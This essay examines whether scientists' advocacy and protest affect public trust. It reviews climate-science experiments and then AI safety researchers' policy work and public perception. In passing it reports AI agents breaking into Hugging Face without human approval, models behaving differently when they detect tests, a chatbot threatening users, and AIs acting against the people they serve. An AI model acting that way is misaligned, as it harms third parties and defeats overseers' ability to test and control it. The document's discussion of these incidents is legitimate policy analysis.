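In 2017, scientists and their supporters rallied across the United States in the March for Science. Matthew Motta (2018) compared surveys taken shortly before and after the rallies. Liberals had become more favourable towards scientists and conservatives less favourable, though according to Dablander and colleagues, attitudes towards scientific research did not divide in the same way. Motta's study has the advantage of using a real event rather than an invented text, but nobody assigned people at random to hear about the march, so other news in the same days could have contributed to the change.

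Friedman (2024) showed American college students a newspaper article about climate change and falling wind speeds. Students worried more about climate change when the article described a scientist's arrest at a protest, and the arrest did not significantly reduce his credibility. But the students were mostly left-leaning and favoured environmental action, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who might object to the protest.

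Dablander's team recruited a broader sample in October 2024 and analysed answers from 2,856 Americans who had read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The article described either a legal march or civil disobedience that led to arrests. Some versions mentioned no scientist among the protesters or their supporters. In others, an environmental scientist named Alex Fraser either endorsed the protest or took part in it.

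Readers trusted environmental scientists in general about equally whichever version they saw, and this held for Republicans and Independents as well as Democrats. The results were 38 times more likely if Fraser's role made no difference to general trust than if it did (a Bayes factor of 38).

They also reported that taking part in the protest did not harm trust in Fraser himself, but the Bayes factor for this result was only 1.85. They had treated 10 as the threshold for sufficient evidence, so the result is close to inconclusive. If anything, readers seemed to trust Fraser slightly more when he took part in the protest than when he only endorsed it.

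Thürmer and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion from two experiments in which each participant rated both an activist scientist and a non-activist. In the experiment they ran in 2024, with 491 Americans, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and interviews. Participants rated the activist 0.15 standard deviations less competent and 0.10 more hypocritical. They agreed with the two scientists' comments about equally.

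But the texts differed in more than whether the scientist attended rallies. The activist said her research was closely aligned with her politics and that she saw no strong divide between them. The other scientist said she presented her findings "as a neutral expert". Some participants may have objected to the activist mixing politics with research rather than to her attending rallies. A biologist who attended rallies but explained how she kept her politics out of her data might be trusted more.

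The experiment they ran in 2025, with 636 Americans, compared a scientist who taught classes and organised lectures with one who organised street protests and had recently been arrested for trying to block a train. The arrested scientist did worse on every measure:

| | Teaching scientist | Arrested scientist | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 6.24 | 5.42 | 0.63 |
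| Integrity (1–7) | 5.98 | 5.33 | 0.47 |
| Benevolence (1–7) | 6.07 | 5.07 | 0.67 |
| Credibility of findings (0–10) | 8.15 | 6.71 | 0.54 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.13 | 0.25 |

Thürmer's abstract describes the negative effects of activism as "small but reliable". That fits the 2024 experiment, but most of these differences are medium-sized. Participants trusted the arrested scientist less than the teacher, but still rated her well above the middle of every scale.

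The loss was larger among people who already had little trust in science, were further to the right politically, or did little for the environment. Self-described activists lowered their rating of the findings from 8.88 to 8.10, while other people lowered theirs from 7.79 to 5.98. Scientists who get arrested in the hope of persuading sceptics may therefore lose the most trust among that group.

### Why the protest experiments disagree

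Dablander's team asked readers how much they trusted Fraser only when he appeared in the article, and he supported the protest whenever he appeared. The experiment therefore compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who only backed it publicly, and it had no condition with a scientist who took no side. If backing the protest reduced trust in him, it would have done so in both versions, and the comparison could not have shown the effect.

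Thürmer and colleagues included a neutral scientist who taught, and borrowed their description of the arrested scientist from Friedman. Their participants rated the arrested scientist about the same as Friedman's students had, but rated the teacher much higher, at 8.15 out of 10 for the credibility of the findings. Thürmer and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had missed the loss of credibility from activism because they compared one kind of advocate with another. It is less clear whether this applies to Friedman's experiment, because accounts of it mention a scientist who taught. But according to Dablander and colleagues, that experiment compared the arrested scientist with one who urged people to take action, and who was therefore not neutral either.

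This explains why the studies disagree about the individual scientist, but not why they disagree about scientists in general. Dablander's team did measure general trust among people who had read about a protest without Fraser, and found no difference, while Thürmer's team found that the arrested scientist reduced trust in her field by 0.25 standard deviations.

Differences in the materials may account for this. Fraser was one detail in a news article, and only 29% of the people whose article mentioned him referred to a scientist's support or participation when they summarised it. Every version also mentioned what "scientists say" about limiting global warming, so even people whose article left Fraser out saw scientists connected with the protesters' demands. Thürmer's participants read a short description of a single scientist and were then asked about other scientists studying the same subject.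 They also saw both the teacher and the activist, which may have made the contrast more noticeable and the effect larger.

The safest reading is that a conspicuous arrest lowers a climate scientist's credibility with much of the American public, compared with saying nothing about politics. Neither team can say how much of that credibility a scientist would lose by only recommending a policy. Researchers could find out by describing the same scientist and findings to different groups of readers, varying only whether she just reports the findings, recommends a policy, endorses a protest, joins it, or gets arrested.

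### The results side by side

The table lists the main results in order of how far the scientist went. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Study | What the scientist did | Compared with | Participants | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Eck and van der Meer | Expressed hope or fear | Neutral tone | 882 | No significant difference |
| Kotcher and colleagues | Made one of six statements, some recommending policies | The other statements | Over 1,200 | Lower only for nuclear power |
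| Beall and colleagues | Recommended a policy | Describing the danger | 2,453 | From −0.38 to +0.29 points out of 8 |
| Zhang | *Nature* endorsed Biden | News of a redesign | 3,885 | Trump supporters: −0.63 to −0.85 SD; Biden supporters: +0.05 to +0.11 SD |
| Alabrese and colleagues | Showed a party allegiance | Neutral profile | 1,704 | −7% to −39% |
| Motta | Scientists and supporters held the March for Science | Attitudes before the march | U.S. survey panel | Up among liberals, down among conservatives |
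| Thürmer and colleagues, 2024 experiment | Attended rallies | Giving lectures and interviews | 491 | Competence −0.15 SD |
| Dablander and colleagues | Joined a protest | Endorsing it | 2,856 in all versions | No clear difference |
| Friedman | Got arrested at a protest | Urging people to act | College students | No significant difference |
| Thürmer and colleagues, 2025 experiment | Got arrested at a protest | Teaching | 636 | Expertise −0.63 SD; findings −0.54 SD |

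The results in different rows can't be compared directly, because the studies used different scales, texts and comparisons. For example, the table doesn't show that an endorsement damages trust more than an arrest. *Nature* lost more trust among Trump supporters than the arrested scientist lost among Americans in general, but the arrested scientist may also have lost more trust among Trump supporters than among Americans in general.

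### What the experiments leave out

Researchers paid participants to read a few paragraphs. Outside an experiment, many people would never hear what the scientist said, and others would hear it from a source that already disliked her. Zhang pointed out that the experiment shows how learning of an endorsement can affect trust, but doesn't measure how much trust *Nature* lost.

Participants also encountered each scientist only once and answered almost immediately. Their reactions might fade within a week, or they might accumulate if the same scientist appeared in the news every month with another demand. A farmer who has worked with a biologist for ten years has far more evidence about her honesty than an invented profile provides, so one petition might matter less to him, or it might feel like a betrayal.

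Participants in these experiments heard no one argue against the scientist, as Beall and colleagues acknowledged of their own study, although people outside an experiment often would. If a biologist recommends removing a dam, for example, a farmers' group could quote her recommendation as proof that her fish counts are biased, and repeat the accusation for years. But the group might attack an unwelcome fish count even if she had recommended nothing, so researchers would need to test whether the accusation does more damage when she has also made a recommendation.

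The audiences in these experiments were members of the public and journalists, while Lackey was especially concerned about officials. Officials may be more tolerant of advocacy, as Smith's story about congressional staff and their favourite lobbyists suggests, or they may be stricter, because they have to defend their decisions in court and may want experts whom the other side cannot easily call partisan. These experiments can't show which is more common.

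Finally, the experiments provide little evidence about whether advocacy changes policy. In Dablander's experiment, a scientist's support for the protest did not increase opposition to drilling, raise support for the activists or lead participants to give more of a possible $100 prize to environmental groups. This counts against the idea that a scientist's presence alone makes a protest persuasive. But one short article is a weak test of a campaign, and, as Thürmer and colleagues noted, protesters often try to attract attention or pressure governments rather than win approval. A scientist could lose some trust and still help get a law passed. Nelson and Vucetich asked opponents of advocacy to weigh its harms against its benefits, and these experiments measure the harms much better than the benefits.

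### How far the results apply to conservation

None of these experiments used a conservation scientist, and Dablander and colleagues warned against extending their results to other kinds of scientist. Climate change is unusually partisan among American voters, whereas disputes over a dam or a butterfly often divide people by where they live and how they earn a living. A conservation biologist who recommends a policy may therefore reveal less about her party than a climate scientist would, and may lose less trust nationally but more among people nearby.

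The comparison between the flu and coastal recommendations is the most helpful. Limits on coastal building resemble many conservation policies because they restrict what owners may do with their land for a wider benefit. The scientist who recommended them gained credibility, but most people who rated him probably owned no coastal land. For a rancher whose pasture becomes critical habitat, a biologist's recommendation may be more like the compulsory flu shot. The rancher's reaction would barely change a national average, but his cooperation may matter more to the species than the approval of a thousand people who live far away.

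The experiments somewhat support Horton's advice that biologists should show nervous ranchers goodwill. In Beall's experiment, people who thought the scientist wanted to serve the public trusted him more, and in Thürmer's 2025 experiment, ratings of the arrested scientist fell most on benevolence. A rancher might likewise react to a biologist's activism by doubting that she cares what happens to him.

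Trump supporters lost less trust in *Nature* if they had expected the endorsement. People may also expect conservation biologists to want species protected, so a biologist who recommends protecting wolves may surprise few ranchers and lose little further trust. But the ranchers may already doubt what she says about wolf numbers, and staying silent about policy would not necessarily change their minds.

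Researchers could test whether advocacy reduces trust in scientists by asking people who live near wolves to judge a biologist's population estimate. Some would read the estimate alone, some would also see several policy options, and some would also see her recommendation. Half of those recommendations should favour more hunting, to separate people's dislike of advocacy from their dislike of the policy.

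## What AI safety researchers have done in policy

Some AI safety researchers work at universities, charities or government institutes, and many work for the companies that build the most powerful systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A comparable situation in conservation would be dam operators employing many of the leading salmon biologists. Researchers in all these jobs have tried to influence policy, acting variously as arbiters, brokers, advocates and protesters.

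### Reports that recommend nothing

In 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared evidence base on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series of reports that followed. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It states that it "does not make specific policy recommendations" and that neither it nor the panel endorses any approach to regulation.

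For most of the report they act as science arbiters, setting out what AI systems can do, what harm might follow and how good the evidence is. In the last part they act more like honest brokers, describing several ways of managing the risks, from technical safeguards to making society more resilient, and leaving governments to choose among them.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. This is inductive risk again. Much as Richard Jeffrey recommended, the report describes the evidence and its gaps and leaves governments to decide which mistake would be worse.

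The writers still had to decide what to include. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, partly because a United Nations panel is looking at broader concerns. That division is sensible, but a minister who reads only this report will learn more about biological weapons than about biased hiring software. Some campaigners thought the writers were too timid about extreme risks. When Bengio's team published an interim update in October 2025, Connor Leahy complained that it omitted or even played down superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and loss of human control. The 2026 edition has a section on loss of control.

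Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed a draft, as did dozens of civil society groups, but the writers had the final say. The list of governments that nominated panel members includes China and India but not the United States, where most of those companies are based. An American official may therefore find the report easier to dismiss.

Bengio is also an advocate. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, names him and Daniel Kokotajlo as experts who campaign for AI safety alongside their research. The report he chairs carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views. Brussard and Tull recommended this separation between what a scientist knows and what he wants done. It is harder to maintain here because readers may already know Bengio's opinions.

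The UK AI Security Institute, which shares the report's secretariat with Bengio's institute in Montreal, has the narrower job of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. When the British government set up the institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. An evaluator in this position can tell officials how often a system completed an attack in a test and leave them to decide whether the company should release the system.

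Bengio and colleagues warn that AI systems increasingly behave differently when they can detect a test, so evaluators may miss dangerous abilities. An arbiter who reports that a system failed to complete an attack should therefore also say how far the test can be trusted.

Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, suggests in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the institute's work can also appeal to officials who care little about AI safety. Whittlestone points out that the same tests can help a government follow new technology or defend itself against foreign threats. Officials with different aims can therefore use the same findings, which is what Lackey wanted from policy-neutral science.

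In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how the agents had behaved and published its findings in August, separately from OpenAI's own report. Companies have reason to play down their failures, so a second, independent account was useful to officials.

Other people can use such findings in advocacy. One campaigner has suggested that citizens phone their representatives and cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason to increase funding for the federal centre that tests AI. Anyone who wanted more water released could likewise use the fish counts from the Snake and Columbia rivers.

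### Open advocates

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had appeared in July.

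Amodei was an issue advocate. He also had a commercial interest, since Anthropic would lose business if it slowed down alone and might gain if its rivals slowed down too. Readers can take this into account because he wrote as the head of the company.

Employees have a different kind of influence. 80,000 Hours points out that companies struggle to replace them, and it credits a 2018 letter from more than 3,000 Google staff with halting the company's work on military targeting. In Fossen's terms, such a letter applies pressure as well as giving a warning, because the employer knows that the people who signed it could leave.

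Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, has briefed Congress on its dangers. An arbiter can brief legislators too, but Hinton has also taken sides on legislation, including the California bill SB 1047. He is also a senior adviser to Bengio's report, so two of the best-known advocates in the field have helped produce the field's main report that makes no recommendations.

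California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required companies that trained the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, co-sponsored the bill, helping to develop and promote it.

Critics accused the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, of a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety tools, and critics said the bill would bring it customers. Hendrycks gave up his shares in response, said he would continue to advise the company without pay, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own investments.

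This was a good answer to the charge that he would profit, and few people on either side of such disputes go so far. But neither owning the shares nor disposing of them showed whether the bill was good. As in the jumping mouse case, people could examine the argument without first determining the motives of the person who made it.

The governor vetoed the bill seven months after Wiener introduced it. A second Wiener bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents. 80,000 Hours says advocates played a crucial role, but admits that campaigners can rarely be sure they caused a success.

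Some researchers have moved into activism. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at it. The protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, far short of the 3.5% of the population that Gardner and Wordley hoped for.

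In April a 20-year-old man was arrested after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a campaign group, which condemned the attack and all violence. Research groups were already nervous about being linked with violence. The Center for AI Safety had parted with its director of public engagement a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

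Political donations may soon matter more than protests. In *The Flood* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when their employers go public, and to spend some of the money on politics. He thinks this could help but warns of a backlash. In a Democratic primary in New York, a network called Public First backed Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety laws, while an industry-funded network opposed him. Bores lost, despite support that Leicht puts at $19 million. According to Leicht, congressional leaders have since encouraged members to avoid taking a stand on AI.

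Backing a candidate is more like *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden than like recommending a safety test. But spending in a party primary may look less partisan than supporting one side in a presidential election.

### Accusations of stealth advocacy

In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, had helped pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. Critics feared that fellows who looked like neutral technical staff would steer legislators towards their funder's worries about catastrophe and away from harms such as discrimination.

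Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan. Outside bodies have also long paid for experts to work in Congress, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science has done since 1973. The reports established who was paying, but not what the fellows advised. A fellow is a stealth advocate if she presents her funder's priorities as scientific consensus, but not if she is open with senators about who pays her salary and says when she is giving an opinion.

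The other common accusation is that AI companies talk about danger to get rules that suit them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's main AI research team, said in 2023 that large companies were encouraging fear of human extinction because heavy regulation would hurt competitors who give their software away. Hinton replied that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat.

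That reply clears Hinton, but not researchers who still work for the companies. Their best defence is that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if the firms wanted strict rules. But a company can support one rule and oppose another, and these companies have many opportunities to do both. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

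Some people in the field share the suspicion. Transformer quotes a survey of 17 AI safety experts, in which the METR researcher Daniel Filan said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. Another respondent, Richard Ngo, said outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the field's stated motives, because those motives often lead to the same actions as a desire for power would.

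Insiders have also criticised groups that conceal how worried they are. In 2025 the director of a Washington advocacy group wrote that some organisations concerned with catastrophic risk tried hard to look like ordinary think tanks. He thought this was bad strategy, because politicians who were fooled would have no reason to call that think tank in particular in an AI emergency, and politicians who weren't fooled would have no reason to trust it.

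The head of a French think tank described a similar case in 2026. About ten groups submitted a joint statement to an international consultation, calling for a shared understanding of "unacceptable risks". Most of the groups privately took catastrophic risks seriously, but the statement did not name any risks. The groups feared that officials who disagreed about the risks would ignore the rest of the statement. The think tank's head considered the omission defensible but declined to sign after two weeks of indecision.

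The ten groups said openly that they wanted international rules but left out their main reason, so their statement falls short of Nelson and Vucetich's standard that an advocate should set out the whole argument. An official who doesn't know what the rules are for will also find it hard to tell whether they work.

Whittlestone sensibly argues that when governments are not interested in AI safety, researchers can look for policies that also serve other goals. Using AI to develop vaccines, for example, could help the economy and protect people against diseases that someone designed with AI. But the other benefit has to be genuine, and researchers should not promote safety policies "under false pretenses".

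This can be hard to judge, as in a fight in Congress that Leicht describes. In 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would have turned the most ambitious state AI safety laws into federal law in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, ran ads against Trahan. Leicht writes that the ads left out the bill's safety benefits and linked the override to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

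Leicht admits that he liked the draft. The group may have sincerely cared about the state laws and believed that losing them would do more harm than the federal rules would do good. But a voter who saw only a candlelight vigil for dead children would not have learned what a group devoted to AI safety thought of the bill's safety provisions.

### Research or advocacy

The Washington director's larger complaint was that the field employed too few advocates. Using websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on U.S. AI governance (how governments and companies should control AI), or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

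He classified people mainly by job title and did not publish the list, though he offered to show it to people with specific questions. He also left out his own staff of ten, who were likely to lose their jobs because most of the field's large donors had refused to fund the group. Counting all ten as advocates would have made the ratio about 3.1 to one. Some researchers also do advocacy on the side, but the ratio was still almost three to one when he assumed that each spent a tenth of their time on it and was half as effective as a professional.

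He explained why this was the wrong way round by comparing it to building houses. A crew of 1,000 should have one full-time surveyor, because a better layout helps everyone else, but in a crew of two, both people should be putting up walls. He thought governance research was like surveying, since it does good mainly by helping advocates persuade people.

The comparison assumes that the builders already know what to build, but even a small crew needs a surveyor if nobody is sure that the ground will support a house. He answered this objection in a later post, arguing that researchers already knew enough to support some basic rules. One was that a company should have to satisfy an outside party, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. He thought the risk would be unacceptable even if only one model in 100 behaved dangerously, and he did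 not claim that disaster was certain.

Some readers were more worried that advocacy would backfire. One pointed out that advocates had worked with the Biden administration on an executive order about AI, after which many Republicans opposed measures they'd had no strong views on before. The director agreed that relying on one party had been a mistake, but concluded that advocates should find sponsors in both parties rather than stop.

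In 2026 the head of the French think tank argued that the main obstacle was a lack of political will, not of research. He acknowledged that his organisation did this kind of advocacy. His best evidence was that companies had not adopted precautions that researchers had already worked out. In one rating of how AI companies manage risk, the highest score was 35%, and a company that copied every good practice found at any of the others would have reached only 59%. He wanted at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three.

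His readers corrected some of his figures. He had written that fewer than 1% of the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation mentioned risks to human survival, and that only one used the word "takeover". A reader who searched the submissions with an AI system found that 108, or 7%, raised concerns such as loss of control. He checked again and found about nine that described the danger in terms of extinction or humanity losing power, so his figure of fewer than 1% was right for that narrower category. The count depended on what the reader was looking for, as it did when Scott and colleagues counted advocacy in journals.

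He had also cited a researcher's estimate that a strong international agreement would reduce the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to about 7%. The researcher replied that he now expected a much smaller reduction, and the author agreed to replace the 7% with 19%. Both numbers are guesses, but the exchange shows one reason why advocates need researchers. Without the correction, an advocate could have told a minister to expect a much larger reduction than the researcher himself now expected.

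Those who put more weight on research think it is why people listen to the field. Leicht, whom Transformer interviewed, considers expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation the field's two greatest assets. He fears that a badly run popular movement could destroy both, and would take up so many other causes that people would forget the most extreme risks.

Transformer still argues for such a movement. It says years of quiet meetings between experts and officials have not worked, and that people anxious about jobs, surveillance or their children are the most likely to pressure politicians. Researchers might gain influence by joining them, but would have less control over what the movement asked for.

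80,000 Hours also favours more advocacy. It cites a survey in which AI safety leaders called advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance, and an expert who would rather someone met 50 people in Washington than wrote 50 pages. But it says a background in technical or policy research can make an advocate more credible, even if most jobs don't require one. The survey shows what the field's leaders think it lacks, which may not be what would persuade legislators.

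Even the 2026 post's author relied on research to get attention. He said that most of his group's presentations to policymakers used a paper on experiments in which AI systems acted against the interests of the people they were supposed to serve. He also accepted that officials invite his group to technical meetings partly because they see it as a serious organisation rather than a campaign. He proposed that some groups work quietly with officials while others campaign in public.

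That would protect the quiet groups only if officials could tell them apart from the campaigners. The field is small, and its organisations often share funders and staff. A senator annoyed by one group's advertisements may not check whether the next visitor is from a different group.

### What the public thinks of AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used national surveys of 1,538 to 1,716 adults to compare Americans' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The table gives some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

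| | AI scientists (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) | Scientists in general (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

AI scientists ranked last on every measure in the table, but the gap was much smaller for competence than for trustworthiness. Like the people in Bhatti and Wald's study, respondents seemed to doubt the scientists' motives more than their knowledge. Overall opinion of AI scientists had not changed significantly since 2024.

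Liberals and conservatives differed much less in their opinions of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher, down from 0.48 a year earlier. In a press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the surveys, Walter said that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

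The ratings may not apply to safety researchers. People who hear "AI scientists" probably think first of those who build chatbots, and may blame them for the consequences that safety researchers warn about. People could therefore trust a researcher who criticises the companies more than they trust AI scientists in general. A researcher who works for a company could find it harder to convince people that she is on their side.

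*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found the same lack of polarisation among 2,519 Americans in October 2025. About 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. But the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, so a researcher could still meet partisan distrust when talking about a danger that people in both parties recognise.

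Eom and colleagues also asked how much of the debate about AI policy should focus on science and how much on the public's values. On average, respondents said 57% should focus on science and 42% on values. Most people therefore seem to want scientific evidence to play a large role in policy decisions, but not to be the only basis for them.

British figures suggest that scientists' employers also affect trust. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports a survey of 4,262 adults by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science. In the survey, 54% of respondents had high trust in climate scientists, 42% in government scientists and 34% in scientists at private companies. The published summary gives no figure for AI scientists, but many AI safety researchers work for companies or government institutes. Trust was also linked more closely to whether people felt scientists were on the side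 of people like them than to judgments of expertise, which supports Horton's advice about goodwill.

None of these surveys tested what happens to trust when an AI researcher recommends a policy. The experiments described earlier do not show this either, because most concern climate scientists and none was designed to test AI safety researchers. In 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest and campaigns, ran an experiment with about 3,500 people. It compared how descriptions of 11 AI harms affected people's willingness to act, but not how they judged the person warning them.

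## How the conservation arguments apply to AI safety

Lackey wrote about salmon and forests, but researchers in other fields can also apply his test of whether their words imply a preferred state of affairs. In *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy*, he listed preferences that ecologists commonly build into their work, including the belief that natural evolution is good and human intervention is not. Many AI safety researchers similarly take for granted that people should stay in control of AI systems, and that a model is better if people can read its reasoning. Most of the public would probably agree, but by Lackey's test these are still preferences, not findings.

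### Testing the field's vocabulary

"Safe" works much like "healthy" in "healthy ecosystem". Nobody argues for unsafe AI, so calling a model unsafe suggests that someone should act, and probably that safety experts should say what to do. But whether a model is safe depends on how it is used, which harms are considered and how much risk someone is willing to accept.

An evaluator could instead write that testers tried 500 times to get nerve agent instructions from the model and failed every time. That leaves a legislator to decide whether the result is good enough, as Lackey wanted. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the model would need dozens of such sentences, and whoever combined them would have to weigh one harm against another. "Meets the regulator's standard for hospital use" would also pass the test, as "degraded as salmon habitat" does, but only if a regulator has written such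 a standard.

Researchers usually call a model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Somebody has to decide whose intentions count, so the term is not purely descriptive. A model that refuses to forge a prescription goes against the user's intentions, but hardly anyone would call it misaligned. A neutral report would give only the behaviour, for example that the model connected to the internet after an instruction not to. It would leave out the hypothesis, included in "misaligned", about why the model did it. Researchers have good reason to keep that hypothesis, because a model that misread the instruction may behave quite differently next time from one that had some other aim. But they should report the behaviour first and argue for the explanation separately.

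The term "dangerous capability" combines something testers can measure with a judgment about who will use it. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that automated tools have long been far better than people at finding security flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became core tools for defenders. A model's skill at finding flaws can likewise help attackers or defenders, just as Lackey's clear-cut forest is worse for owls and better for sparrows. "The model found 40 of 50 flaws" is neutral, but it omits the warning, so a legislator may not know whether 40 is alarming.

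The thresholds in company safety policies are choices about acceptable risk, like the biologists' survival targets, even if they look scientific. A company might promise extra safeguards for any model that gives a novice "significant" help in making a biological weapon. A trial could show that novices complete 30% of the steps with the model and 20% without it, but the company would still have to judge whether that difference is significant. Unlike the biologists, a company has to pay for its own caution, so its bias is probably in the opposite direction, toward accepting more risk.

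Competition can affect thresholds too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A competitor's release does not make OpenAI's own model any less risky, though OpenAI could argue, as a matter of strategy, that holding back alone achieves little. 80,000 Hours' summary of the rule, "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", also fails Lackey's test, because "cuts corners" implies that the requirements were worth having.

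The attack on Hugging Face shows how labels can point towards different remedies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls it an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", which suggests limits on the systems. A writer for the security blog WeLiveSecurity objected to blaming a rogue agent and called the attack a human failure to control the agents, which suggests better procedures at OpenAI. Both writers could accept the foundation's plainer account that the agents exploited flaws in a test environment and entered Hugging Face's networks without any person's approval, but did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers.

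### Whose values and whose duty

Lackey's claim that scientists have no special right to decide questions of value applies to AI with little change. An AI researcher may know better than anyone how often a model breaks its instructions, but that knowledge does not determine how long a delay to new medicines is acceptable in exchange for a safer model. Delayed medicines were one of the downsides of a pause discussed on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*.

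The duty to warn of great harm may be stronger in AI than in conservation, because a company researcher may see a danger that outsiders cannot discover. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, left Anthropic before his stock options vested. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon then wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives", in posts that drew more than 100 million views. "Gambling" is a value judgment, and a colleague with the same evidence might have called the risk reasonable. The duty to warn most clearly supports telling people what that evidence is.

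Fossen's defence of protest applies less well to AI, because it depends on powerful interests obstructing the warnings. The heads of the most powerful AI companies have been giving warnings themselves. *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, names competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles to slowing down. Protesters could still press governments to make companies slow down together, but they would need a different justification from Fossen's.

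### How much evidence to require

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in a 2024 article that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" AI policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that setting the standard too high makes the evidence harder to get.

They argued that the existing evidence is already biased. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure. And a good record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth. Anyone who waits for evidence instead of looking for it will therefore neglect some risks more than others.

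Casper and colleagues distinguished two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process regulation limits how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Ignorance can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process regulation produces information. They listed 15 process rules, including registering large models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

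They also compare recent calls for evidence about AI to statements about tobacco in 1965 and climate change in 1990. The resemblance is striking, but people who sincerely want evidence use the same words. Their complaint about disclosure is stronger. Five of the 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and founders of AI firms, had company ties that the article did not mention. As with Dan Hendrycks's shares, these ties do not make the argument wrong, but readers should have known about them.

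Bommasani's group published a revised argument in July 2025, this time listing many of its members' company ties. The group acknowledged that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. It recommended that governments encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Casper and colleagues would call these rules process regulation. Currently, a researcher who bypasses a model's safeguards to study misuse may be breaking the company's terms of service.

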